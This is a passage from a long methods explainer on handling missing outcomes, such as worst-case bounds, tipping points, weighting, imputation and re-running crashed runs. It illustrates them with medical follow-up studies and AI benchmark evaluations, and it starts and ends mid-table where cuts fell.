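| Success if all the missing succeeded | 93.6% | 94.3% |

The putty did 3.3 points better among the children who returned. The true difference could be anywhere from 36.8 points in the putty's favour to 13.6 points against it, before allowing for sampling error. Bardakçı and Arslanparçası rightly conclude that the study cannot show which material is better.

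The reported row counts all missing outcomes as failures and gives the putty a lead of 22.6 points. This is not the worst case for the comparison, although it looks cautious. It penalises the powder more only because more of the children in that group stayed away. Counting every unscored case as wrong likewise penalises an AI model that was run over an unreliable connection. Clinical trialists avoid this by reporting two opposite scenarios, "best-worst" and "worst-best", which assume that the missing patients did well in one group and badly in the other.

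Bounds can also show that the missing cases could not overturn a result. A November 2026 experiment in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* tested whether the open model gpt-oss-20b would do worse on the same steps when they were part of a longer task. The model worked through chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Each of 100 chains had a 48-step version and a 96-step version that began with the same 48 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times.

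It did, but 69 of the 800 runs on the longer version gave no readable answer, compared with at most 17 of 800 in any other version. The size of the effect depends on how one counts them:

| Treatment of unreadable runs | Drop in accuracy on the shared 48 steps |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures, as planned in advance | 0.315 |
| Dropped from every version | 0.270 |
| All 69 counted as correct on the shared steps | at least 0.228 |

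The last row gives the lower bound for the effect because it counts every unreadable long run as a success and every unreadable short run as a failure. The opposite assumptions give the upper bound, 0.336. The planned estimate has a sampling margin of about 0.055, so the drop in accuracy remains clear even at the lower bound.

The first conclusion holds despite the 69 unreadable runs, but a second result from the same experiment is less secure. When the model received the same long list of numbers but had to return 96 results instead of 48, accuracy on the first 48 fell by 0.114. Counting the unreadable runs as correct could reduce the drop to 0.027. The sampling margin is about 0.05, so in that worst case the data would not rule out zero effect.

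### When failures are rare

If an evaluation finds a failure rate of 1% and 5% of the outcomes are missing, the bounds are

lowest rate = 0.95 × 1% = 0.95%

highest rate = 0.95% + 5% = 5.95%

Losing 5% of outcomes is a small loss for a registry, but if the recorded rate is 1%, the true rate could be about six times as high. The upper bound stays within double the recorded rate only if no more than about 1% of outcomes are missing. As a rough rule, anyone who wants to show that a failure is rare has to keep missing outcomes at least as rare.

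Omitted tasks have come to matter more in coding benchmarks as models have improved. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the best score had reached 97.00% by September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. The best model's 3% failure rate is smaller than the share of tasks that OpenAI left out in 2025, which was 4.6%, or 23 tasks. Leaving them out made little difference when GPT-5 was failing a quarter of the tasks, but the same omission could now more than double the best model's failure rate.

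Long medical follow-up has the same difficulty. *Immediate Full-Arch Maxillary Rehabilitation Supported by Four Implants* followed dental patients for 15 to 20 years and lost 38.8% of them to follow-up. The implant failure rate was 6.9% in the best case and 40.6% in the worst.

The true rate is often far below the upper bound. For deaths in the HIV programmes in Malawi and Mozambique, the bounds are about 2.6% and 24.6%, while the estimate after tracing was 7.1%. Anyone who planned for the upper bound would have expected more than three times as many deaths as were estimated after tracing.

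### Assuming that missing cases do no better

A modest assumption can rule out part of the range. If missing cases fail at least as often as recorded ones, p0 cannot be lower than p1, and the complete-case rate becomes the lower bound:

p1 ≤ p ≤ (1 − m)·p1 + m

For the registry, this narrows the range from 8–28% to 10–28%. The range narrows more when failures are common. If the recorded failure rate is 60% and a fifth of the outcomes are missing, it shrinks from 48–68% to 60–68%.

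The opposite assumption, that missing cases fail no more often than recorded ones, makes the complete-case rate the upper bound. When failures are rare, this removes almost the entire range of possible values. In the example with a 1% failure rate, the range would be 0.95% to 1%. This assumption greatly helps a developer who wants to reassure people about a rare failure, so the developer should have strong evidence for it.

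For patients, the evidence tends to favour the first assumption, but not everywhere. *Addressing Dichotomous Data for Participants Excluded from Trial Analysis*, a guide for people who pool trial results, cites only limited evidence that patients who drop out do worse. Tracing patients lost to follow-up showed a large difference in outcomes in African HIV programmes and little or none among Norwegian spine patients.

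In AI evaluations, the assumption is believable for timeouts but much less so for safety filters, and an evaluator can apply it to some missing cases and not to others. Suppose a model fails 270 of 900 scored tasks (30%), while another 60 tasks time out and filters block 40 more. The worst-case bounds on the failure rate across all 1,000 tasks are 27% and 37%. If at least 30% of the timed-out tasks would have failed, that adds at least 18 failures and raises the lower bound to 28.8%.

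Lowering the upper bound requires an assumption that limits how badly the missing cases did. One option is to assume that they failed at most k times as often as recorded ones. The highest possible rate is then p1·[1 + m·(k − 1)], where p1 is the failure rate among recorded cases and m is the proportion of cases missing. *How far can we go?*, a review of dental implants, used k = 5. The studies it pooled had tracked 237 of 422 implants, with a failure rate of 8%. Assuming that the untracked implants failed five times as often raised the overall rate to 22%. The choice of five is open to argument, but readers can see it and substitute their own number.

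Chen and colleagues narrow the bounds from both sides by using other information about the missing cases. A customer who leaves no rating may still have left a chat transcript, which a language model can use to estimate their satisfaction. The estimate can be inaccurate, as long as it is unrelated to whether a customer left a rating among customers with the same true rating and the same recorded characteristics. In tests on real customer-service dialogues with partly simulated data, the method narrowed the bounds by about 89%. An evaluator could try the same with the logs of unscored runs, but a crash would often violate the requirement because it cuts the log short and so affects the estimate directly.

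### How different the missing cases would have to be

*Tipping-point analysis* starts from the conclusion and works backwards. Instead of choosing a value for p0, the analyst calculates the value at which the conclusion would change, then considers whether the missing cases could plausibly have done that badly. If the conclusion is that the failure rate is below some threshold t, the tipping point is

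p0 = [t − (1 − m)·p1] / m

Suppose a hospital will keep using a treatment only if it fails in fewer than 15% of patients. Its registry has 1,000 patients, of whom 20% have missing outcomes, and the failure rate among the rest is 10%. Recorded failures therefore make up 8% of all patients, and the tipping point is (15% − 8%) / 0.2 = 35%. Keeping the treatment is the right decision unless it failed in at least 70 of the 200 patients with missing outcomes, which would be at least three and a half times the recorded rate.

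Whether that is plausible depends on the setting. At the tipping point the registry would have recorded 80 of 150 failures (53%) and 720 of 850 successes (85%), so the ratio a/b would be 0.63. The hospital's decision would stand if its losses were like those in the study of four Norwegian hospitals, where the rates among respondents and late repliers imply a ratio of about 0.86. The decision would be wrong if its losses were like those in the HIV programmes in Malawi and Mozambique, where the ratio was about 0.45.

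For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the tipping point is about 15 of the 23 omitted tasks, or 66%. GPT-5 would have kept its lead on the full set of 500 if it had solved more than that. At its success rate on the other tasks, it would have solved about 17, so its lead depended on roughly two tasks. Even with no tasks missing, a lead of 0.4 points would mean little, because the sampling error of a score on 500 tasks is about two points.

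When both groups have missing outcomes, there are two unknowns, and the tipping point becomes a boundary between pairs of values. In the dental study, the powder would overtake the putty in these cases:

| Failures among the 5 missing putty patients | The powder does better if this many of its 17 missing patients failed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible |
| 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 2 or fewer |
| 3 | 3 or fewer |
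| 4 | 5 or fewer |
| 5 | 6 or fewer |

One failure in each missing group would reverse the order. That is plausible, so the putty's small lead among the children who returned is very weak evidence that it works better.

*Bias and Loss to Follow‐Up in Cardiovascular Randomized Trials*, a review of 91 heart-disease trials, shows that a realistic test can be much less demanding than the worst case. In the worst case for the missing patients, 33% of the trials lost their statistically significant result. The review then assumed that missing patients had heart attacks or other such events one to three times as often as followed patients, and varied the ratio separately in the two groups. Between 2% and 16% of the trials lost significance, depending on the ratios. At least half of the trials that failed the worst-case test therefore kept their result when missing patients in the treated group had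 events up to three times as often as followed patients.

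## Corrections that rest on assumptions

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to guide a decision. To get a single corrected rate, an analyst has to make an assumption about the missing cases that the recorded data cannot confirm. Most corrections assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that missing cases fail as often as recorded cases with the same characteristics. Others allow the outcome itself to affect whether it is recorded, but they need a different assumption.

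### Weighting the recorded cases

*Inverse probability weighting* uses recorded cases to represent similar cases whose outcomes are missing. The analyst needs a list of all cases, with the characteristics that might explain why some lack outcomes. The analyst then estimates each case's probability of having a recorded outcome, usually with a logistic regression, and weights each recorded case by one divided by that probability. Researchers weight patients in tracing studies the same way, but they know the probability of selection because they drew the sample themselves.

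Suppose an evaluator runs an AI agent on 600 short tasks and 400 long ones, and the long runs crash more often:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks run | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Outcomes recorded | 570 (95%) | 240 (60%) | 810 (81%) |
| Failures among those recorded | 57 (10%) | 120 (50%) | 177 (21.9%) |
| Weight of each recorded task | 1 / 0.95 = 1.05 | 1 / 0.60 = 1.67 | |
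| Failures after weighting | 60 | 200 | 260 (26.0%) |

The complete-case failure rate of 21.9% is too low because long tasks fail more often and are under-represented in the record. Weighting restores them to 40% of the total and raises the rate to 26%. That figure is correct only if the missing long tasks would have failed half the time, like the recorded ones. If 80% of them would have failed, the true rate is 30.8%, and weighting has removed less than half of the bias.

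Weighting also requires *positivity*, meaning that every kind of case must have some chance of a recorded outcome. If all 400 long runs had crashed, there would be no long-run outcomes to weight. If only four had finished, each would count as 100 tasks, and one more failure among them would raise the overall failure rate by ten points.

An outcome can go missing at several stages, and the analyst can model each one separately. *Adherence to antiretroviral therapy and drug resistance impact evolving viral suppression*, a study of Kenyan children and adolescents born with HIV, required blood results from two visits. It multiplied the probability of a result at the first visit, the probability of returning, and the probability of a result at the second visit. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is about 0.65, and a patient with both results gets a weight of 1/0.65, or about 1.54. An evaluator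 could do the same for a run that has to finish, produce a readable answer and get a readable verdict from the grader.

The choice of characteristics can matter a great deal, as in malaria trials. When parasites return after treatment, either the drug failed or the patient caught a new infection, and laboratory tests cannot always distinguish the two. Only patients whose parasites return can have an indeterminate outcome, so *Dealing with indeterminate outcomes in antimalarial drug efficacy trials* gives cured patients a weight of one and puts all the extra weight on the recurrences with a known cause.

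In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 80 are cured and 20 have a recurrence. Tests establish the cause of ten recurrences, and six of those are drug failures. Dropping the other ten patients gives a failure rate of 6 in 90, or 6.7%. Weighting all 90 remaining patients up equally to make up for the ten dropped gives the same rate. Doubling the weight of only the ten recurrences with a known cause gives 12%. The same issue arises when a program accepts exact matches automatically and sends all other answers to an AI grader. Only answers sent to the grader can end without a verdict, so the extra weight belongs on the answers it did grade.

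### Filling in the missing outcomes

*Multiple imputation* fills in the missing outcomes instead of reweighting the recorded cases. The analyst uses the recorded cases to build an outcome model, which predicts the probability of failure from a case's characteristics, and then draws an outcome at random for each missing case using that probability. In the example, a missing long task has a 50% chance of being filled in as a failure, and a missing short one has a 10% chance. The analyst repeats this perhaps 20 times, varying the probabilities a little each time because they are estimates, and averages the resulting failure rates. The average will be close to the 26% that weighting gives.

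Averaging alone would understate the uncertainty, because nobody observed the imputed outcomes. If K is the number of completed datasets, the usual formula adds a term for how much they disagree:

total variance = average variance within a dataset + (1 + 1/K) × variance between datasets

Weighting and imputation agree in this example because both assume the same failure rate within each group. With dozens of characteristics, the two methods rely on different statistical models and can disagree. In *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting*, Seaman, White and colleagues (2012) note that weighting needs only a model of which cases are complete, while imputation needs a model of everything that is missing. Imputation is generally more precise, but either method can be badly biased if its model is poor and much of the data is missing. They also describe a hybrid that imputes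 isolated gaps and uses weights for larger blocks. For example, a registry could impute the answer to one skipped question and use weights to represent patients who returned no questionnaire.

### Combining an outcome model with a response model

A *doubly robust* estimator uses both an outcome model and a response model, which predicts whether a case has a recorded outcome. Let h be the predicted probability that a case fails and q the estimated probability that its outcome is recorded. Let Y be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and R be 1 for a recorded case and 0 for a missing one. The estimate is the average, over all cases, of

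h + (R / q) × (Y − h)

The estimator predicts the outcome of every case, then corrects the predictions using the weighted errors on the recorded cases. Suppose the outcome model leaves out task length and predicts that 20% of all tasks fail, or 200 in total. The recorded short tasks had 57 fewer failures than predicted, and the recorded long ones had 72 more. Weights from the response model raise these differences to 60 and 120, which fully corrects the outcome model's error and gives an estimate of 200 − 60 + 120 = 260 failures.

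It also works the other way round. If the outcome model correctly predicts 10% and 50%, the errors in each group add up to zero, and wrong weights do no harm. If both models ignore task length, the estimate falls back to the complete-case rate of 21.9%. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, give the bias for cases of a given kind as

(1 − π / q) × (h − μ)

where π is the true probability of recording and μ the true failure rate. The bias is zero if either q equals π or h equals μ. But the formula holds only when outcomes are missing at random. If missing cases fail more often than recorded ones of the same kind, the estimator has no protection.

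In *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) tested the estimator on human ratings of messages in OpenAssistant Conversations, a collection of chats in which volunteers wrote both the prompts and the assistant's replies. The data included 81,937 messages from 9,808 conversations, rated for qualities such as creativity and humour. The researchers hid some of the ratings and tried to recover the true averages. When they dropped the unrated messages, their confidence intervals did not contain the true averages, while the doubly robust estimates came close to them.

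For humour, the interval covered the true average only after Zeng and colleagues accounted for how similar messages in the same conversation are. An evaluator who runs each task several times needs the same adjustment, because ten attempts at each of 100 tasks provide less information than single attempts at 1,000 tasks. The rule for hiding ratings used only recorded facts, such as the text and its language, so the ratings were missing at random by design. The test therefore shows that the method works when ratings are missing at random, but real users may choose what to rate for reasons that do not appear in the text.

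Tigre and Souto tested what happens when the assumption fails. They studied companies that use AI models to simulate customers and want to correct the results with a survey of real people. They took two datasets in which everyone had answered, hid some of the answers 1,000 times under each of several rules, and computed doubly robust estimates with 95% confidence intervals. The recorded characteristics included the AI model's prediction for each person.

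| Quantity estimated | Intervals covering the truth, missing at random | Intervals covering the truth, missing not at random | Average error, missing not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the Democratic Party (0–100) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 5.3 points |
| Warmth towards the Republican Party (0–100) | 96.1% | 0.4% | 5.7 points |
| Share of products that people would buy | 96.7% | 4.2% | 1.8 percentage points |
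| Score on behavioural economics questions | 95.2% | 1.4% | 0.04 on the study's scale |

The 4.2% is the best of the four results. An error of 1.8 percentage points might not matter much to a company, but the intervals were so narrow that they almost never included the true value. A larger survey would make them even narrower. Tigre and Souto chose how strongly the outcome affects recording, and how badly the method fails depends on that choice, so these figures do not show how it would perform in other surveys.

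Their simulations also showed that when outcomes are missing at random, double robustness protects the estimate better than it protects the margin of error. If only the outcome model was right, the estimates were nearly unbiased, but in some settings as few as 88% of the nominal 95% intervals covered the truth.

### Modelling how the outcome affects recording

The economist James Heckman published a well-known *selection model* in 1979. It has one equation for the outcome and another for whether the outcome is recorded, and it lets the unexplained parts of the two be correlated. If both parts follow a normal distribution, the average recorded outcome is

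xβ + ρσ × φ(zγ) / Φ(zγ)

xβ is the average outcome for cases with characteristics x, whether recorded or not, and zγ measures how likely a case is to be recorded. ρ is the correlation, σ is the spread of the outcome, and φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. The analyst estimates zγ from the pattern of gaps, adds the ratio φ/Φ to the outcome regression, and leaves that term out when calculating the average for everyone. Yes-or-no outcomes need a slightly different version.

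The method works best with a variable that affects recording but not the outcome. Suppose a registry randomly selects 1,000 of its 2,000 patients for a reminder call. Of the patients selected, 800 respond and 176 of them (22%) report a failed operation. Of the other 1,000, 600 respond and 108 of them (18%) report one. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the calls added about 200 respondents and about 68 failures, a rate of 34%, which suggests that patients who respond only after a reminder do worse.

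The outcomes of the 20% who do not answer even when called are still unknown. If they also fail 34% of the time, the overall rate is 24.4%. A selection model with normal distributions extrapolates the rise in failure rate among more reluctant patients, which puts this group's failure rate near 50% and the overall rate at about 27.5%. The data give no reason to prefer either figure. Without a variable like the random call, even the evidence that reluctant patients do worse would depend on assuming a normal distribution.

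A *pattern-mixture model* makes the assumption easier to see. The analyst estimates the failure rate among recorded cases and then states how far the missing cases differ, often as a multiple of the odds of failure. With the 1,000 tasks from before, applying the multiple within each group gives:

| Odds of failure among missing tasks, relative to recorded ones | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
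| Half | 23.2% |
| Equal (missing at random) | 26.0% |
| Double | 28.9% |
| Four times | 31.4% |

The recorded data cannot show which row is right, so the multiple has to come from a traced sample, similar studies or expert judgement. An analyst without such evidence can still report results for a range of multiples, much as in a tipping-point analysis.

### Using contact records

Records of how many contacts each response took can provide some evidence about the people who never respond. Suppose a registry of 1,000 patients sends a questionnaire and then one reminder:

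| | Failed operations | Successful operations |
|---|---|---|
| Replied to the questionnaire | 100 | 450 |
| Replied to the reminder | 60 | 180 |

Assume that patients with a failed operation have the same chance, a, of replying each time. If there are F such patients, aF reply to the questionnaire and a(1 − a)F to the reminder. These counts are 100 and 60, so 1 − a = 60/100, a is 0.4 and F is 100/0.4 = 250. The same steps for successful operations give a reply rate of 0.6 and a total of 750. The estimated failure rate is therefore 25%, compared with 160 in 790, or 20.3%, among those who replied.

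The two totals add up to 1,000, the number of patients in the registry, which partly checks the assumption. If the registry had 1,200 patients, 200 would be unaccounted for. They might be people who never answer letters, and the contact records would contain no information about their backs.

*Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* describes HIV research in which researchers searched for dropouts with increasing effort. When they had accounted for 59% of the dropouts, estimated one-year mortality was 10.5%. It rose to 12.9% at 64% and to 19.6% at 81%. Extending a straight line through the last two estimates to 100% would give about 27%, but this assumes that the patients nobody found resemble those who took the most effort to find. A similar extrapolation would be doubtful in NORspine, where patients who never replied smoked much more often than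 those who replied late.

### Shadow variables

A *shadow variable* is a measurement that exists for every case and is related to the outcome but, among cases with the same outcome, unrelated to whether the outcome was recorded. Suppose an AI model reads every customer's chat transcript and flags those in which the problem seems unsolved. It flags 80% of the customers who said their problem was unsolved and 20% of those who said it was solved. Among customers who gave no answer, it flags 44%. If the flag behaves the same way for them, and p0 is their true rate of unsolved problems, then

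0.44 = 0.80 × p0 + 0.20 × (1 − p0)

which gives p0 = 40%. The flag is often wrong, but that does no harm because the recorded cases show how often it is wrong in each direction. The method fails if the error rates differ for the missing cases. For example, if the model flags 30% of solved problems among customers who did not answer, perhaps because their transcripts are shorter, the true p0 is only 28%.

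A yes-or-no flag can provide enough equations to determine a yes-or-no outcome in this way, but too few for a rating from one to five. Chen and colleagues call such a flag a weak shadow variable when it provides too few, and calculate the lowest and highest average ratings that fit the equations. On 3,300 dialogues from a Chinese online retailer, this narrowed the worst-case bounds by 89%, from 2.05 points to 0.23. Annotators had rated all of the dialogues, and the study used AI models playing customers to select which ratings to treat as missing.

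The best results came from having the AI model answer a plain factual question, such as whether the issue was resolved, from a neutral auditor's point of view. When the model imitated the particular customer instead, its replies could predict the rating better, but they were also more likely to reflect the traits that make people leave ratings, which breaks the assumption. When the assumption is doubtful, Chen and colleagues let the analyst specify how large a violation to allow, and the bounds widen as the allowed violation grows.

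The midpoints of their bounds were also about 41% closer to the truth than estimates from older methods, including a selection model and a pattern-mixture model. That comparison is not very informative, because the selection model had no variable that affected only recording, and the pattern-mixture model assumed no difference between missing and recorded cases with the same AI measurement.

### Young HIV patients in southern Africa

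Nyakato and colleagues compared naive and corrected estimates for real missing patients in *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy*. One group was 79,876 HIV patients aged up to 24 in five countries. Clinics had lost track of 58% of them. Tracers looked for 680 of the lost patients and found out whether 462 of them were alive. The other group was 6,728 children in South Africa's Western Cape province, where clinics had lost track of 26%. The researchers linked records across the public health service and found 76% of the lost children.

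Three of their methods did not use the traced or linked outcomes. They dropped the lost patients, censored them (counted them as alive until their last visit and left them out afterwards), or imputed their outcomes from patients still in care. The other three either included the traced or linked outcomes in the imputation or weighted the patients who had been found so that they represented all the lost ones.

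Of the six methods, censoring gave the lowest estimate of two-year mortality in both groups, 6.0% in the five countries and 4.0% in the Western Cape. It counted the time lost patients were known to be alive but none of their later deaths. Naive imputation gave the highest estimate in the five countries. It probably assigned too many deaths to lost patients who were very young and severely ill, because such patients often died while in care.

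The clinics' own records contained 4,164 deaths, or 5.2% of all patients in the five countries. If the lost patients died at the 13.4% rate found among those who were traced, a rough calculation gives a total of about 10,400 deaths, or 13.0% of all patients. On that estimate, the clinics had recorded only about 40% of the deaths.

The naive methods also distorted the trend over time. Dropping lost patients made those who started treatment from 2016 onwards appear to die at 0.14 times the rate of those who started before 2014. Censoring gave a ratio of 0.20, naive imputation gave 0.98, and the corrected methods gave 0.79. Most of the apparent improvement came from deaths that clinics had not yet learned about. The published table has identical figures for all three corrected methods, which looks like a copying error, so the 0.79 may not apply to each of them.

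Weighting can be checked against patients whom researchers followed closely. Kiragga, Castelnuovo and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up*, did this in Uganda, where 176 traced patients stood in for 806 lost ones:

| | Uncorrected mortality | After weighting | Closely followed research patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year after starting treatment | 5.6% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
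| Three years | 7.4% | 18.5% | 19.0% |

Weighting removed about half of the gap at one year and nearly all of it at three years. The agreement is encouraging but only approximate, because the research patients may have differed from ordinary ones and the weighted one-year figure has a wide confidence interval (5.8% to 21.2%).

In the Western Cape, record linkage could detect a death only if the child died in a health facility in the province, so it missed children who died at home or after moving away. A national population register can reveal such deaths among adults, but few of the children's records included an identity number. Of the linked children, 3.4% had died, compared with 13.4% of the traced patients in the other countries. Better healthcare in the Western Cape may explain part of that difference.

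Weighting could not correct for the gap because the extra data were themselves missing not at random. A child who died at home usually remained unlinked, and weighting then replaced that child with linked children, nearly all of whom were alive.

The results are also evidence against using a correction estimated elsewhere. In one of the five countries, 41.9% of the traced patients had died, compared with 7.7% of those the clinic had not lost. In another, 4.8% of the traced patients had died, compared with 19.6% of those not lost. Some of the traced samples were small, but a pattern-mixture model that took its multiple from one of these two countries would have moved the other's estimate in the wrong direction.

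### Which assumptions an evaluator can defend

Weighting and doubly robust estimation need a list of every case, including the missing ones. Tigre and Souto would not correct a survey unless the company knew whom it had invited. An evaluator has such a list for the run, and the log of a missing case often continues until the case is lost. A registry typically records a patient's age, smoking and symptoms before surgery, but little about the following year, when the patient's health may affect whether they reply.

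The assumption of missing at random is easiest to defend for failed calls to an overloaded provider, because evaluators understand how this loss happens better than most registries understand their non-response. In the earlier example, where one call in a thousand fails, a finished run of 5 calls should count as 1.005 runs, and a finished run of 200 calls, which had an 82% chance of finishing, should count as 1.22. These weights are correct only if every call has the same risk of failing, which the evaluator can check by comparing error rates over time and between tasks.

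Weighting cannot correct for runs lost to a time limit, however detailed the log is. Every run that needs more than the limit is cut off, so there are no finished runs of that length to weight more heavily. Unless the evaluator counts a timeout as a failure, they have to estimate the missing outcomes, either with a model that extrapolates beyond the limit or by stating how they assume missing runs differ from recorded ones. Content filters cause the same problem when they block every attempt at a question.

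Evaluators do have a source of outcome models that registries lack, because many AI models attempt the same questions. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, use *item response theory*, which comes from educational testing. It estimates the probability that AI model i answers question j correctly as

1 / (1 + exp(−(a_j × θ_i + b_j)))

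where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is how easy the question is, and a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a provider error removes one result, the model's other answers and other models' answers to that question can predict it well. A registry can never observe how other patients would have fared with the same back. The prediction will be wrong, though, if a model tends to lose its results on questions that are unusually hard for that model in particular.

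Qu and colleagues also show that the same cause of missing data can be classified in different ways. In one simulation, they treat safety refusals, rate limits and slow connections as causes of data missing completely at random. In another, they hide every wrong answer to some of the questions. They say these questions could represent ones that trigger safety mechanisms. Their method still ranked the simulated models well, presumably because the unaffected questions provided enough information. But every remaining answer to an affected question is correct, so those answers alone are not enough to determine how often the models fail on it.

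Outcomes lost to container crashes are harder to defend as missing at random, because a crash often depends on the approach the agent chose, which can differ between two runs of the same model on the same task. An evaluator could include memory use and installed packages in the response model, but it is probably more honest to state an assumed difference in outcomes between crashed and completed runs and try several values for it.

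An evaluator can also create the variable that a selection model requires, which affects whether an outcome is recorded but not the outcome itself. For example, the evaluator can randomly assign runs to two access routes with different error rates. The choice of route should not affect the answers as long as both routes serve exactly the same AI model. A randomly assigned memory limit would not work, because Anthropic found that looser limits also let agents solve tasks they would otherwise have failed.

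When crashes cut some logs short, the evaluator can reduce the problem by having the AI reader judge only the first 20 steps of every run, including the runs that finished. The shadow-variable assumption would still fail if, among runs that would have ended with the same result, those with early trouble were more likely to crash. To look for signs of this, the evaluator can test whether the early judgement predicts large memory use or many failed calls, after adjusting for the recorded result.

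## What running a case again recovers

If a registry misses a patient's outcome in the two years after an operation, it can only find the patient and ask, because those years can't be repeated. An AI system can attempt the same task again from the same starting files, with no memory of its first attempt, so an evaluator who loses a run to a crash can start another. This is common enough that AI companies build tools for it. Mistral's *Retry failed records* describes a function that finds the failed records in an evaluation, such as 5 out of 500, re-runs only those and patches the new results into the original run.

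Re-running a crashed case produces a new outcome, which may differ from the one the crashed run would have produced. Tracing a patient, by contrast, finds the outcome that the registry failed to record, such as a death that had already happened. The registry equivalent of a re-run would be replacing a patient who never replied with another of the same age and diagnosis who did.

A second attempt at a case can differ a good deal from the first. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in twelve set-ups on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, ten times per set-up. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its next token) to zero did not remove the variation. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of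 their tokens and then followed different strategies.

Results on single problems vary much more between runs than whole scores do. In one of the set-ups, the model DeepSWE-preview would solve 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. It would solve the other 37.4% in some attempts and fail them in others, so the replacement for a crashed run could easily get a different verdict from the one the original would have got. In an extreme example from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 (out of 1) across runs from an identical starting state.

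### Recovering the original outcome

If the agent finished and saved its work and only the grading failed, the evaluator can recover the original outcome by grading that work again. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has copied the output files out of the agent's container when the agent stops and graded them in a separate container, so the team can regrade the same files whenever it corrects a test. In Inspect, the command `inspect score` grades a saved log without running the evaluated model again. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* shows how to grade a log with several grader models in turn and keep the old scores beside the new ones.

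Evaluators can easily re-run a case when they only needed to regrade it. Inspect does not retry when it cannot read a grader's verdict. But if the call to the grader fails with an error and the evaluator has turned on `retry_on_error`, UK AISI notes that Inspect can repeat the whole sample, including the model's response. It then replaces a good response with a new one because the grader was unavailable. *SWE-Residual* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over half-finished work, has a better rule. If grading fails after the agent has finished, the evaluators regrade the saved final state where possible and otherwise repeat the run.

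*Accelerate Bench* (2026) measured how much more a score changes when an agent repeats a task than when its finished work is regraded. Agents in the benchmark try to speed up scientific programs, which are then timed and checked to make sure they still give correct results. For two agents, the evaluators graded the finished programs twice more and compared the spread in scores with the spread across three independent runs.

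| | GPT-6 Astra | Hy4-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the score between regrades | 1.45 points | 1.57 points |
| Standard deviation of the score between runs | 2.48 points | 4.42 points |
| Programs whose correctness changed on regrading | 3 of 96 | 7 of 77 |

With only three runs per agent, these spreads are rough. The last row shows that regrading does not always reproduce the original verdict either. Seven of the ten programs whose verdicts changed had numerical errors close to the permitted limit, and on many tasks the grading software draws new test inputs each time. A grader that compares a reply with an answer key would give the same verdict every time.

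A run that breaks off halfway has no finished work to grade, but the evaluator may be able to *resume* it from where it stopped. This is the closest equivalent of tracing, because it shows how that particular run ends. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system that logs each token as the model produces it, so that the model can continue from the log after a hardware fault. UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* describes an option that saves each sample's state at intervals for the same purpose, and UK AISI has made retries of failed samples start from the latest saved state.

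What happens after a run resumes from its saved state is still partly random, but a run that was going badly when it stopped resumes with the same problems. Resuming is less useful when the run itself caused the crash. For example, if an agent's programs filled the container's memory, they may well fill it again a minute after the run resumes.

### When re-running removes the bias

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 1,000 times on each of two tasks. On task A, the agent succeeds 90% of the time and 95% of runs complete. On task B, it succeeds 20% of the time and 50% of runs complete. Within each task, a run that was going to succeed is as likely to crash as one that was going to fail.

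| | Task A | Task B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Completed | 950 | 500 | 1,450 |
| Successes among those completed | 855 | 100 | 955 |
| Successes if nothing had crashed | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |

Dropping the crashed runs gives a success rate of 955 / 1,450, or 65.9%. The true rate is 1,100 / 2,000, or 55%. The dropped runs come mostly from the harder task, so the score is too high.

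Now the evaluator retries each crashed run until it completes. The 50 missing runs of task A yield about 45 successes, and the 500 missing runs of task B yield about 100. The total is 855 + 45 + 100 + 100 = 1,100 successes, which gives the true rate of 55%.

A re-run is therefore a form of imputation. It fills each gap with an outcome from a completed run of the same task. This is correct if outcomes are missing at random within each task. The evaluator does not need a statistical model to predict the outcome, because running the AI system again produces it. Weighting the completed runs by 1/0.95 and 1/0.50 would also give 55%, but only because each task had many runs. Many evaluations run each task once. If that run crashes, the task has no completed run to weight, but the evaluator can still re-run it.

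### When re-running keeps the bias

The result changes if a run's chance of crashing depends on how well it is going. Suppose an agent attempts one task 1,000 times, and 600 of those runs would succeed if nothing crashed. Crashes stop 5% of the runs that would succeed and 30% of those that would fail, perhaps because the agent starts more programs in the failing runs and uses up the memory.

The evaluator then sees 570 successes and 280 failures, a success rate of 67.1%. Of the 150 crashed runs, 120 would have failed. When the evaluator runs those 150 again, the new attempts have the same chances of succeeding, failing or crashing as the first ones, so about 127 complete and 67.1% of those succeed, and the rate is the same in the next round.

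The same result holds for any number of retries. Let s be the true success rate, and let c1 and c0 be the completion rates of runs that would succeed and runs that would fail. An attempt crashes with probability q, so the chance of reaching the second attempt is q, the third q², and so on. With retries, the success rate among completed runs is

s·c1·(1 + q + q² + …) / {[s·c1 + (1 − s)·c0]·(1 + q + q² + …)}

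The sum in parentheses appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels regardless of how many retries the evaluator allows. The result is the same rate the evaluator would get by dropping the crashed runs.

The table compares this task with tasks A and B:

| Retries allowed | Tasks A and B (true rate 55%) | Single task (true rate 60%) | Worst-case bounds for the single task |
|---|---|---|---|
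| None | 65.9% | 67.1% | 57.0% to 72.0% |
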